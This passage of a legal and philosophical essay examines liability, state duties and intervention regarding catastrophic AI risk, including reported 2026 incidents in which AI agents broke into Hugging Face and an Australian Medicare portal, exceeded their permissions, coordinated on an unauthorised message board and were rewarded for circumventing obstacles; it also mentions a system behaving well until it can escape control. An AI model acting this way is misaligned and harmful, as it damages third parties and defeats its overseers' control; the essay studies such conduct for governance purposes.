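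Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would suppress useful services. A developer earns only part of the value of a good answer about medicines but would pay for every death that followed from one, so it would make its model refuse sensible questions about doses. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that governments subsidise beneficial kinds of AI. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't solve the problem, because refusing any particular question would still save the developer money. The objection is weaker against a rule confined to catastrophes, since a model can give advice about medicines without being able to bring down a power grid. It still partly applies to cybersecurity, because the same skill at finding flaws helps both attackers and the people who repair them.

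### Harms larger than the company

Mass harm raises a problem for both rules because a developer can't pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets that can choose among three safety regimes for a system that might cause $200 billion of damage. The first three columns below are his figures, and the totals add the cost of each regime to the expected loss.

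| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total for society | Total for the developer, strict liability | Total for the developer, negligence, if the advanced regime is reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10m | 1% | $2,010m | $60m | $60m |
| Advanced | $50m | 0.5% | $1,050m | $75m | $50m |
| Comprehensive | $200m | 0.1% | $400m | $205m | $200m |

The comprehensive regime is by far the best for society. Under strict liability, however, a purely self-interested developer chooses the basic one, because a disaster can cost it only $5 billion, and a 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $50 million. Negligence works better if judges accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, because the developer can then escape liability by spending another $40 million. Ramakrishnan rightly counts this in favour of negligence. But with his numbers, negligence can't get the developer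 to adopt the comprehensive regime. If judges demanded it, the developer would have to spend an extra $190 million to avoid the $50 million expected loss, so it would go back to the basic regime.

Weil proposes making developers pay for near misses. He imagines an AI system that struggles to recruit people for a drug trial and manipulates them into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Weil would have the court award them compensation, plus punitive damages for the much larger disaster that the same fault could have caused. If there are a thousand near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms a thousand times larger than a company could insure against, but only ten times larger if there are ten. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), he would also require developers to carry more insurance as their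 models' dangerous capabilities grow.

This approach is ingenious, but it requires courts to set damages for a disaster that never happened. It also relies on dangerous systems revealing themselves in small ways first, and Weil acknowledges that a shrewder system might behave well until it could escape human control.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states to adopt. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous. Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would be strictly liable if a model kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A developer could not argue in its defence that its model acted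 on its own. One that published a model's weights would be liable for five years for any foreseeable catastrophe caused with them. Businesses that only use the model would be exempt. The main practical argument in the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is kept inside the developer's laboratories.

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes blanket strict liability for AI harms, partly because AI products can be as different as a treadmill and a demolition robot. This objection hardly applies to a bill about catastrophes, and Henderson favours special legislation for activities with catastrophic potential. He also argues that no theory of tort justifies a separate rule for AI harms. This is a better objection to the bill, which would make D strictly liable for a blackout even though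 a maker of ordinary software would be liable for the same blackout only if it had been careless. The institute answers that reasonable care can't eliminate the danger from frontier AI.

A more practical weakness is that the bill neither requires insurance nor provides damages for near misses. It makes D liable for disasters that would bankrupt it and leaves the incentives in the table unchanged.

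### Duties before anyone is hurt

Compensation can't do much for the dead, so the moral duty not to endanger people has to be met in advance. Some statutes now impose duties at that stage:

- The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Under Article 55, their providers must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.
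- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report certain safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise the alarm.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties of planning and reporting on large developers.

Ramakrishnan notes that the two American laws require safety protocols against human misuse and against a model doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. But the laws mostly regulate procedure. Under SB 53 the developer decides how much risk is acceptable and then has to follow its own plan, so D could publish a lenient plan and comply with it in full. The courts give the law some force, because judges treat the breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence. They also normally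 treat compliance as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, so following a careless plan wouldn't protect D from being sued.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are less precise but more demanding. Under them, companies should avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms through their own activities, and should try to prevent harms directly linked to their products through their business relationships. They should look for such harms in advance, act on what they find and help to remedy any they cause. This responsibility doesn't depend on whether the government is willing to meet its own responsibilities, so S's inaction doesn't excuse D. A company whose own activity may cause harm should take the steps needed to prevent it, which for D could well mean ending the training run. However, the principles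 are not legally binding, so no court will enforce them against D as they stand.

### The breach of Hugging Face

For six days in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a research institute, found that about 700 agents took part directly and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). OpenAI said the agents were trying to complete hacking evaluations. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was behind most of the activity (Underhill, *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, 2026).

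No injuries have been reported from the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read 956 stored secrets. Around the end of May, an OpenAI team had seen one agent using the message board and others reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI later found that in some training runs it had rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in ways it had not intended.

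OpenAI also took some days to understand what had happened. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that autonomous agents had attacked it, and OpenAI contacted the company to ask whether it was affected. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that the attackers were its own agents (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It disclosed the incident the next day.

In a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have a strong case that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care, because OpenAI had two warnings and pausing an evaluation is a small burden. This kind of danger was also foreseeable. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had described, as an example of careless development, a test in which a model writes a computer worm that escapes the test environment. OpenAI could answer that its staff did assess the alert and that the signs look clearer in hindsight. There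 is little independent evidence on this point. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the warnings in May and June.

The claim could still fail because negligence law protects people's bodies and property much more readily than their finances, and Hugging Face's losses may consist largely of staff time and investigation costs. To close this gap, Ramakrishnan would have courts recognise a duty of care where an AI agent does something that would be a serious wrong or a crime if a person did it. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from such behaviour alone, unless the developer persuaded the jury otherwise.

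Under strict liability, nobody would need to argue about the alert of 27 June, but a court would first have to classify AI development as abnormally dangerous. The model bill wouldn't help Hugging Face, because nothing on the public record comes near its thresholds. Weil's proposal for punitive damages fits the case best, since the same agents could presumably have broken into the systems of a hospital or a power company.

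The statutes fit this case less well. An escape that injures nobody does not count as a reportable loss of control under SB 53, although the agents' behaviour might fall under a separate heading for models that deceive their developer. The EU's Act largely excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it may not have covered the internal model. A company that took the UN principles seriously would have acted on what its own staff found in May. The law requires the least of developers when nobody has been hurt, which is awkward because a warning is most useful then.

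### Must one developer stop if the others go on?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once had the best-known promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it not to continue developing more dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, replaced this commitment with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If two developers are level and both follow this rule, neither will pause, however dangerous they think their systems are.

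By September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for slower AI progress, provided that others slowed down too. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed unilaterally to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Neither the policy nor the essay commits Anthropic to pausing alone.

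The best case for continuing rests on the interests of the people in danger. They care about whether they survive, and it is no comfort to them that D would not be to blame. If a rival, E, will build the same system a few months later with weaker safeguards, they gain nothing from D's pause. The pause may even leave them worse off, because a careful developer that drops out has less influence over how others behave. D's duty was meant to keep these people safe, so insisting on it when it makes them no safer looks like rule-worship.

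This reasoning can be sound, but the fact that others will continue isn't enough to make it so. Suppose E's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and D's has a 4% chance. If only the first system to be finished matters, and D would finish first, then D lowers the risk from 10% to 4% by continuing. But if each system is dangerous in its own right, and the risks are independent, building both raises the chance of at least one catastrophe to 13.6%. D would have to reduce E's risk to 6.25% to bring the combined risk back to 10%. Misuse and escapes from testing are dangers of the second kind, since they can happen whether or not a model was finished first.

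The best argument against continuing development is that each developer is responsible for the harm it does, even if others would cause the same harm anyway. Two factories stand on a river, and the waste from either would be enough to poison the town downstream. Each manager says, truthfully, that the town will be poisoned whether or not he stops. If this excuses one manager, it excuses both, and nobody has done wrong in poisoning the town. That is very hard to accept. It is more plausible that each manager owes it to the townspeople not to poison them, whatever the other does. The excuse is even weaker for AI developers, because each one's refusal to stop is part of why the others think stopping is pointless.

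The tugboat owner couldn't excuse himself by pointing to what other owners did either, but his case was easier, because a radio would have protected his cargo no matter what the other tugs carried, whereas a pause by D may protect nobody. D's strongest defence is therefore a lesser-evil justification, which permits someone to harm or endanger innocent people because this prevents much greater harm. The justification would outweigh D's duty but not remove it, so D would still owe something to the people it put at risk. D would need evidence that outsiders could check, showing that its continuing lowers the total danger. It would also have to take every reasonable precaution, compensate anyone it harmed, and stop when the justification no longer applied.

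Much of the dispute is also about giving up the race altogether, but most pauses are far smaller than that. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some of its model work and delayed Astra without waiting for its competitors to do the same, and it still released the model in September. A developer that knows its containment is leaking can hardly justify further testing on the grounds that a rival might gain a few weeks. For longer pauses, D can at least offer to stop if its rivals do. The offer doesn't commit D to anything until they accept, and if D won't make it, competition is probably not why D continues.

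## What does the state that hosts a developer owe?

A developer that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals, but the government of S can order every developer on its territory to pause on the same day. It can also send inspectors into D's buildings, which no other government may do without S's consent. In 1928 Max Huber, arbitrating a dispute between the United States and the Netherlands over an island, held that a state's exclusive right to act on its own territory carries a duty to protect the rights of other states there. So if S keeps A, B and C from acting against D on its territory, S has to protect them from D.

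Under international law, the state that hosts a developer has a duty to other states to prevent serious harm that crosses its borders, and a duty to people to protect their lives.

### Fumes, mines and greenhouse gases

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to pay for the earlier damage, and Canada and the United States sent the rest of the dispute to arbitrators. In 1941 the arbitrators held that no state has the right to let its territory be used in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, provided there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

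In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held Albania responsible because it must have known about the minefield and gave no warning. The court said every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The judges let Britain prove Albania's knowledge by inference, because Albania controlled the area where the evidence was. B would need the same latitude, since it can't search D's servers.

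Lawyers call the principle behind these cases the *no-harm rule*. The International Law Commission, a group of experts who draft rules for the General Assembly, set it out in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. The articles cover lawful activities that risk significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. The state where the activity takes place must assess the risk, require authorisation for the activity, and notify and consult the states it may affect. Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, but courts treat parts of them as existing law.

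The words "physical consequences" are hard to apply to software. The Commission meant them to exclude harms such as those one country's monetary policy does to another's economy. A virus designed with D's system would clearly qualify. An agent that shut down B's power stations probably would too, because people would freeze, but one that only copied B's files might not.

The ICJ's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change is relevant here because private companies produce so much of the pollution. Hausfeld's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, a law firm's summary, explains that a private company's conduct is not attributable to the state, but that the state may be responsible for failing to regulate the company with due diligence. Applied to AI, this means that S answers only for its own failure to act on D. The court also held that a state can't escape responsibility because other states contributed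 to the same harm, which weakens S's excuse that a rival abroad is building a similar system.

Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* notes that states owe the international community as a whole a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate. A country can therefore complain of a breach even if it suffers no special injury. If the same holds for dangers to all humanity from AI, even distant C could hold S to account, though a right to complain is much weaker than a right to intervene.

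Advisory opinions don't bind states, although Slaughter and May's *ICJ advisory opinion on States' climate-related obligations* expects this one to be especially influential because all fifteen judges agreed. A greater limitation is that the opinion concerns greenhouse gases, whose dangers scientists broadly agree on. It helps to show what S owes if D's work is dangerous, but not whether the work is dangerous.

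### The right to life

B may decide not to press a claim against S, perhaps because it depends on S for trade, but human rights law gives people claims of their own. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, forbids governments from taking life arbitrarily and requires them to protect it.

In 1991 experts warned the Turkish authorities that methane might explode in an Istanbul rubbish tip beside poor families' homes. The authorities did not make it safe, and two years later an explosion killed 39 people. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated their right to life. It said a state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008) the court applied similar duties to mudslides, so the danger doesn't have to come from a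 person. A state could therefore owe people protection from an AI system that no human controls.

Human rights treaties bind states, not companies. The developer therefore has no direct legal duty under them, but the state that hosts it has a duty to regulate it.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, use these materials to argue that states must already regulate AI against the risk of human extinction. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

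1. AI may cause human extinction. Experts disagree about the probability, but it isn't zero.
2. Under the precautionary principle, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. (This is close to the wording of the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment.)
3. The principle belongs to general international law and is not confined to the environment.
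4. It requires states to act and does not merely excuse them if they do.
5. The right to life requires states to prevent threats to life, including threats from private companies and threats that cross borders.
6. That duty covers grave threats that remain uncertain.
7. So states must assess the risks of AI and regulate its development.

The argument is valid, or near enough, but several of its premises go further than the law they rest on.

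The claim that precaution belongs to general international law is the shakiest. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a "trend" towards making it customary law, which binds states through their settled practice. A World Trade Organization panel had noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general or customary principle. Druzin and colleagues record both statements in a footnote and reply that states have already extended precaution from the environment to chemicals, biotechnology and food safety. This shows that the principle can be extended, but governments often did so by treaty, and they have agreed to nothing comparable for AI. The closest is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, under which parties need only assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses they consider incompatible with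 human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Even where the principle applies, it may only permit S to act. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a government setting health policy may rely in good faith on a minority opinion from qualified sources. By the same reasoning, S could restrict D's products based on the evaluators' findings, without waiting for D's engineers to agree. But this doesn't establish the conclusion, which is about what S must do.

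To close the gap, Druzin and colleagues use another part of the seabed chamber's opinion, which links precaution to due diligence. The chamber said that a state that sponsors mining companies fails in its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". This is a much better foundation because it treats precaution as part of carrying out a duty states already have. The 2001 articles also support this approach, since they count an improbable disaster as a risk. S can therefore still owe a duty to other states even if precaution never becomes a separate rule.

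#### People in other countries

In a 2017 opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state can be responsible when activities on its territory cause significant damage to people abroad. Druzin and colleagues think this clearly covers AI. But the European Court of Human Rights took a narrower view in 2024, in a case that six young people in Portugal had brought against Portugal and 32 other countries over climate change. It held that the harm the other countries' emissions might do to the six was not enough to give those countries jurisdiction over them.

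Human rights law is even harder to apply to the two most important host states, the United States and China. The United States has joined the Covenant but holds that it doesn't apply outside American territory, and it has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, on which the 2017 opinion mainly rests. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is customary law and so binds every state. Few people would dispute that the ban on arbitrary killing is customary law, but it is far less clear that custom requires a state to regulate an uncertain danger to foreigners.

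Whether S's duty extends to people abroad doesn't matter very much for extinction, because S owes its own citizens protection and can't protect them from extinction without protecting everyone else. It matters for smaller disasters, such as one caused by an agent that S's companies test at home but that does all its damage in B.

#### How much evidence is enough?

In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), which concerned a killing that the police had failed to prevent, the European Court asked whether the authorities knew or should have known of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person's life. Nobody can show that D's system poses such a risk to a particular person. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, applies a less strict test. Its General Comment No. 36 requires states to respond to reasonably foreseeable threats, and adds that a state may violate the right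 to life even if nobody dies. It expressly endorses a precautionary approach, but only for the environment.

Druzin and colleagues also cite *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered the threat to Torres Strait Islanders from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead. The islanders won on their rights to home and culture, but the majority found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. The Istanbul case is also weaker support than it looks, because methane in a rubbish tip is a familiar hazard and experts had warned about that site. These decisions support a duty to deal with known hazards and, more weakly, with distant ones, but they offer little guidance on a danger whose existence experts dispute.

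A nonzero chance of disaster can't be enough to oblige the state to act, because almost anything carries one. The evidence needed presumably depends on what the state would have to do. Asking D for its test results is a small burden, so a plausible indication of danger should suffice. Banning a system that might lead to new medicines requires stronger evidence.

The legal scholar John McGinnis would postpone regulation aimed at preventing extinction until regulators know more, because he considers the benefits of AI certain and the danger speculative. This is a reasonable objection to bans, but it hardly applies to inspections, since regulators need them to learn more. Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis draws on, accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability.

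S also has better evidence than governments generally do, because the evaluators warned about D's particular system. S is therefore much closer to the position of the Turkish authorities in 1991 than to that of a government that has only read a survey of worried scientists.

### A duty to try

*Due diligence* is the duty to use the means reasonably available to prevent harm from activities under a state's control. It is a duty of conduct, not of result, so the state must make a proper effort but need not succeed. Suppose AI systems escape from laboratories in two countries and do the same damage abroad. The first government had licensed its developer, tested the system and inspected the containment, but the system escaped through a flaw that nobody knew about. The second had never asked what its developer was doing. Only the second has breached its duty, so the victims of the first escape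 may have no claim against the first government, even though they suffered the same damage.

The standard a state must meet rises with the danger, the state's knowledge of it, and the state's resources. A government that hosts a company capable of training the most advanced models can hardly claim to lack resources.

A state can also breach its duties before anyone is hurt. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the environmental risks of a road it built along a river on the Nicaraguan border, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road did significant harm. By the same reasoning, S could be in breach while D's system is still in the laboratory.

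S can choose its own methods, but due diligence would require at least four things of it.

S has read the evaluation, so it can't claim ignorance. It should also require D to report dangerous capabilities and incidents, and it should employ people who can understand the reports, because a government that avoids learning about a danger is not being diligent.

The state should require D to get a licence before training a system above some level of capability. Licensing only at release would be too late for a system that might escape during testing or that thieves might copy. The 2001 articles require authorisation in advance, and fresh authorisation for a change that makes an activity dangerous.

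The host state has a duty to inspect D, because a written safety plan doesn't show that the containment works. Inspectors need access to D's systems and staff, and they need to come back because both the model and its safeguards will change.

**The power to stop.** S must be able to halt training and willing to do so. If it receives a credible warning of mass deaths, S should order D to pause while a second group of evaluators checks the first group's findings. If they find the danger exaggerated, training can resume after a delay of some weeks. If they confirm it, S must keep D from continuing until somebody has dealt with the danger. S should also tell B and C what it knows, as Albania should have warned the British ships.

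S might satisfy its duty in other ways, but its government has done nothing since it read the evaluation, and it is hard to see how that could count as diligence.

### What host states do now

The European Union comes closest to these requirements. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, most leading developers train their models outside the EU, and the Commission can't send inspectors to California, for example, to stop a training run.

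The United States hosts more of these developers than any other country and has relied mainly on promises and state laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord, and the Associated Press reported that Trump called it an agreement to "self-police". A voluntary scheme can still be part of due diligence if it works and the government checks that it does, but it gives the government no power over a company that refuses to stop. Oweke's *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* reports that the administration wants federal legislation to replace differing state laws, but that a divided Congress is unlikely to pass it soon.

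Britain's AI Security Institute has the expertise to test leading models, but it does so by agreement with the companies and cannot compel them to take part. The government's 7 September update on AI listed no bill on frontier AI, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive one.

China has binding rules. Many providers of generative AI services to the public must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and further rules on AI that imitates human interaction took effect in July 2026. Registration resembles a licence, but the rules for generative AI mostly concern content and don't apply to a company that develops a model without offering it to the public.

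As of early October, none of these four rules required a developer to get permission before training a dangerous system, so S could copy any of them and still let D continue.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, the first known case of an AI agent breaking into a government site. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or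 password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of agent runs. It notified Australia on 10 September by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs, where nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

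The damage was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, and told Information Age that the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor". Prime Minister Anthony Albanese nonetheless called the breach unacceptable and conveyed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

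Suppose Australia brought a claim against the United States as OpenAI's host state. Much of what it would need is missing:

| Question | What is established | What Australia would still have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a duty? | States may not knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states | That a binding duty of due diligence covers harm done through computer networks |
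| Was the harm significant? | The agent got into non-public files | Harm well beyond what ministers have described |
| Did the United States know? | OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August | That the American government knew of the danger in June, or should have |
| Did it fail to take care? | OpenAI chose for itself when to notify Australia | Which reasonable measure the government omitted |
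| Did the failure matter? | OpenAI's agent caused the breach | That the measure would probably have prevented it |

Australia's case in the first row is harder to make than it looks. In 2021 the United States told the UN that it had not found the state practice needed to make due diligence a general legal obligation in cyberspace. Other governments disagree, but Australia would be relying on a rule that the United States does not accept. It would also need American consent to take the case to the ICJ, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s. The right to life would not help either, since nobody's life was in danger.

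Australia's case is probably weakest on what the US government knew. Some OpenAI staff had seen agents reaching the internet without permission around the end of May, before the breach, but a company's knowledge does not count as its government's. Australia could argue that the US government would have known if it had required companies to report such incidents. That is a fair criticism of American policy, but a tribunal would have to find that a diligent government would have had such a rule by June 2026, when few governments did.

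Australian law offered little more. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law and that the police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of a report doesn't settle whether there was a crime. In November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review and promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. The legislation is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. For now, officials only have to consider reporting requirements, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The new regulator may make it riskier for companies to stay silent, but it will have no authority inside an American laboratory.

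It would be easier to hold the United States responsible for a second breach. The Medicare case and the attack on Hugging Face are now public, and OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. If another agent escapes from an American laboratory next year and disables a hospital in Sydney, the US government won't be able to claim that it had no warning or that its own companies opposed a reporting rule.

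## When may outsiders intervene?

The government of S has read the evaluation and done nothing, so it has probably breached its duty of due diligence, and B and C have a legitimate complaint. But that doesn't entitle them to stop D by any means. If a lock-keeper is about to open the sluice above a swimming boy, a passing cyclist may shout at the lock-keeper and pull his hand off the lever. Whether she may push him into the lock depends on what else would work and how sure she is that the boy is there.

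### From offers of help to armed force

Outsiders can respond to D in at least six ways, and a justification for one of them may be no justification for the next.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Legal position | What outsiders need to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of help, such as expert evaluators | Mostly the state that offers | Lawful | Nothing, since S can refuse |
| Demand for inspection | D, which may lose secrets | Outsiders may ask, but inspectors need S's consent | A plausible indication of danger |
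| Export controls | D and the exporter's own companies | Generally lawful, subject to trade agreements | Good reason to think the exports would help dangerous work |
| Sanctions | Many people in S who have nothing to do with D | Often lawful, depending on treaties | Serious danger and a fair chance that S will give way |
| Covert disruption | D, its customers and perhaps bystanders | Usually a breach of S's sovereignty, and possibly a use of force | Strong evidence, and that open measures would fail or come too late |
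| Armed force | Those who die in the attack or in a war that follows | Unlawful except in self-defence or with Security Council authority | Overwhelming evidence, and that nothing milder would work |

An offer of help isn't an intervention, because S can decline it. A demand for inspection becomes one when outsiders back it with a threat.

A's intervention is the easiest to justify. D has no right to A's chips, so A takes nothing from D by refusing to sell them, much as a shopkeeper may refuse to sell petrol to a man who talks about burning down his house. A may have to answer to its own chip makers for the lost sales, but it doesn't need to prove that D's system would kill anyone.

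Sanctions are harder to justify because they hurt people who had no say in what D does, but the law is fairly permissive about them. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by arming rebels. It did not consider the American trade embargo a breach of the customary rule against intervention, though the embargo did breach a treaty between the two countries. If S has breached a duty it owes to B, B may also suspend some of its obligations to S until S complies, as long as B's response is proportionate and involves no force.

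Covert disruption may stop D without killing anyone, but voters and courts can't check a secret operation, and S can't comply with a demand that nobody has made. Damage may also spread to the hospitals and businesses that use D's computers. And tampering with an AI system may make it less reliable without making it weaker.

### The conditions for a just war

Suppose B is considering an air strike on D's data centre. The just-war tradition sets six main conditions, including these three. B needs a *just cause*, which is usually an armed attack on itself or on people it is defending. D wrongs B's people by exposing them to a serious risk, but nobody is attacking them. The strike must also be a *last resort*, so B must have tried milder measures or have good reason to think they would fail. B can hardly claim this while A is still delivering chips. Finally, the strike's harm must be in *proportion*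 to the harm it prevents.

B also needs a reasonable *prospect of success*. Destroying one data centre achieves little if D keeps copies of its system elsewhere. B must act with the *right intention*, to end the danger and not to cripple a competitor. One sign would be an offer to call off the strike if D pauses. Finally, somebody with *legitimate authority* must make the decision. That once meant any sovereign, but many people now think a war of this kind needs the Security Council's approval.

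A strike that meets all six conditions may still kill people who have done nothing wrong. On a common view, soldiers who join an invasion thereby lose their right not to be attacked, which philosophers call *forfeiture*. D's managers may have forfeited some protection by knowingly endangering millions. But the night cleaner at the data centre and the family across the road have not, so B could defend killing them only as a lesser evil.

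### The law on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The Charter contains two exceptions. Under Article 51, states keep their "inherent right" to defend themselves and each other if an armed attack occurs, until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. Under Article 42, the Council may authorise force to maintain or restore international peace if it considers peaceful measures inadequate.

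The Council can act against a threat to the peace without waiting for an attack, so it could lawfully authorise a strike on D now if nine of its fifteen members agreed and no permanent member vetoed it. B can't lawfully act alone on the same evidence, because there has been no accident in D's laboratory, and even an accident would hardly count as an armed attack by S.

Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, follow most authorities in reading the Charter as allowing a state to use force without the Council only under Article 51. Article 2(4) is a general ban, and when a general ban comes with a stated exception, we normally assume that it still covers other cases. Some philosophers think the law is less clear. Dipert (2006), in *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, points out that the Charter nowhere says Article 51 is the only exception.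 He concludes that preventive war is not clearly illegal, though he doesn't call it clearly legal.

### Why AI strains the idea of imminence

Many lawyers think a state may strike first if an attack is *imminent*. The classic statement of this view comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, accepted that such an act could be self-defence only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A strike against an imminent attack is *pre-emptive*. *Preventive force* is force against a threat that is not yet imminent. A strike on D would be preventive.

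Imminence matters for two reasons. When an army is massing at the border, its target can be fairly sure that an attack is coming and has little time to try anything else. In most wars, the evidence and the urgency grow together as the attack approaches.

With AI, the last chance to prevent a harm may come long before anyone can be sure there is a harm to prevent. Suppose D will finish training a system in March, and the system could escape or thieves could copy it soon afterwards. Any deaths might come a year later, or never. By the time people are dying, copies may be running in twenty countries, and a strike on D's data centre would be useless. A dangerous training run also looks much like a harmless one from outside, whereas outsiders can photograph troops gathering for an invasion.

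One response is to treat a threat as imminent when the last opportunity to stop it is about to pass. This definition would cover D, but also a great many other cases. Governments that fear a rising rival nearly always believe that their chance is slipping away, and they can rarely prove it. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge the dilemma, noting that Britain and France had better reason to see Germany as a threat in 1939 than in 1936, but that by then Germany was harder to stop.

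### Dipert's defence of rare preventive wars

Dipert argues that imminence has no moral importance of its own. He imagines a violent neighbour who has attacked your family before and has sworn to do it again. No police will come. You learn that he has just received a weapon that would kill all of you at once, and you can disable it only by a surprise attack that will probably kill him. You don't know whether he will use the weapon tomorrow or next month. Dipert thinks you may attack first, provided your evidence is good enough. You would learn nothing you need to know by waiting, and you might be killed.

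Dipert applies the same reasoning to states. A preventive attack is permissible if the threat to a nation's existence is substantial, an attack will eventually come, that attack will be unjust, and waiting would seriously increase the danger. The government must also have strong, objective grounds for believing each of these. Imminence is a useful rule of thumb because people usually learn more as time passes, so the earlier a government wants to strike, the better its evidence has to be. He stresses that he is defending a permission, which doesn't settle whether a state ought to attack.

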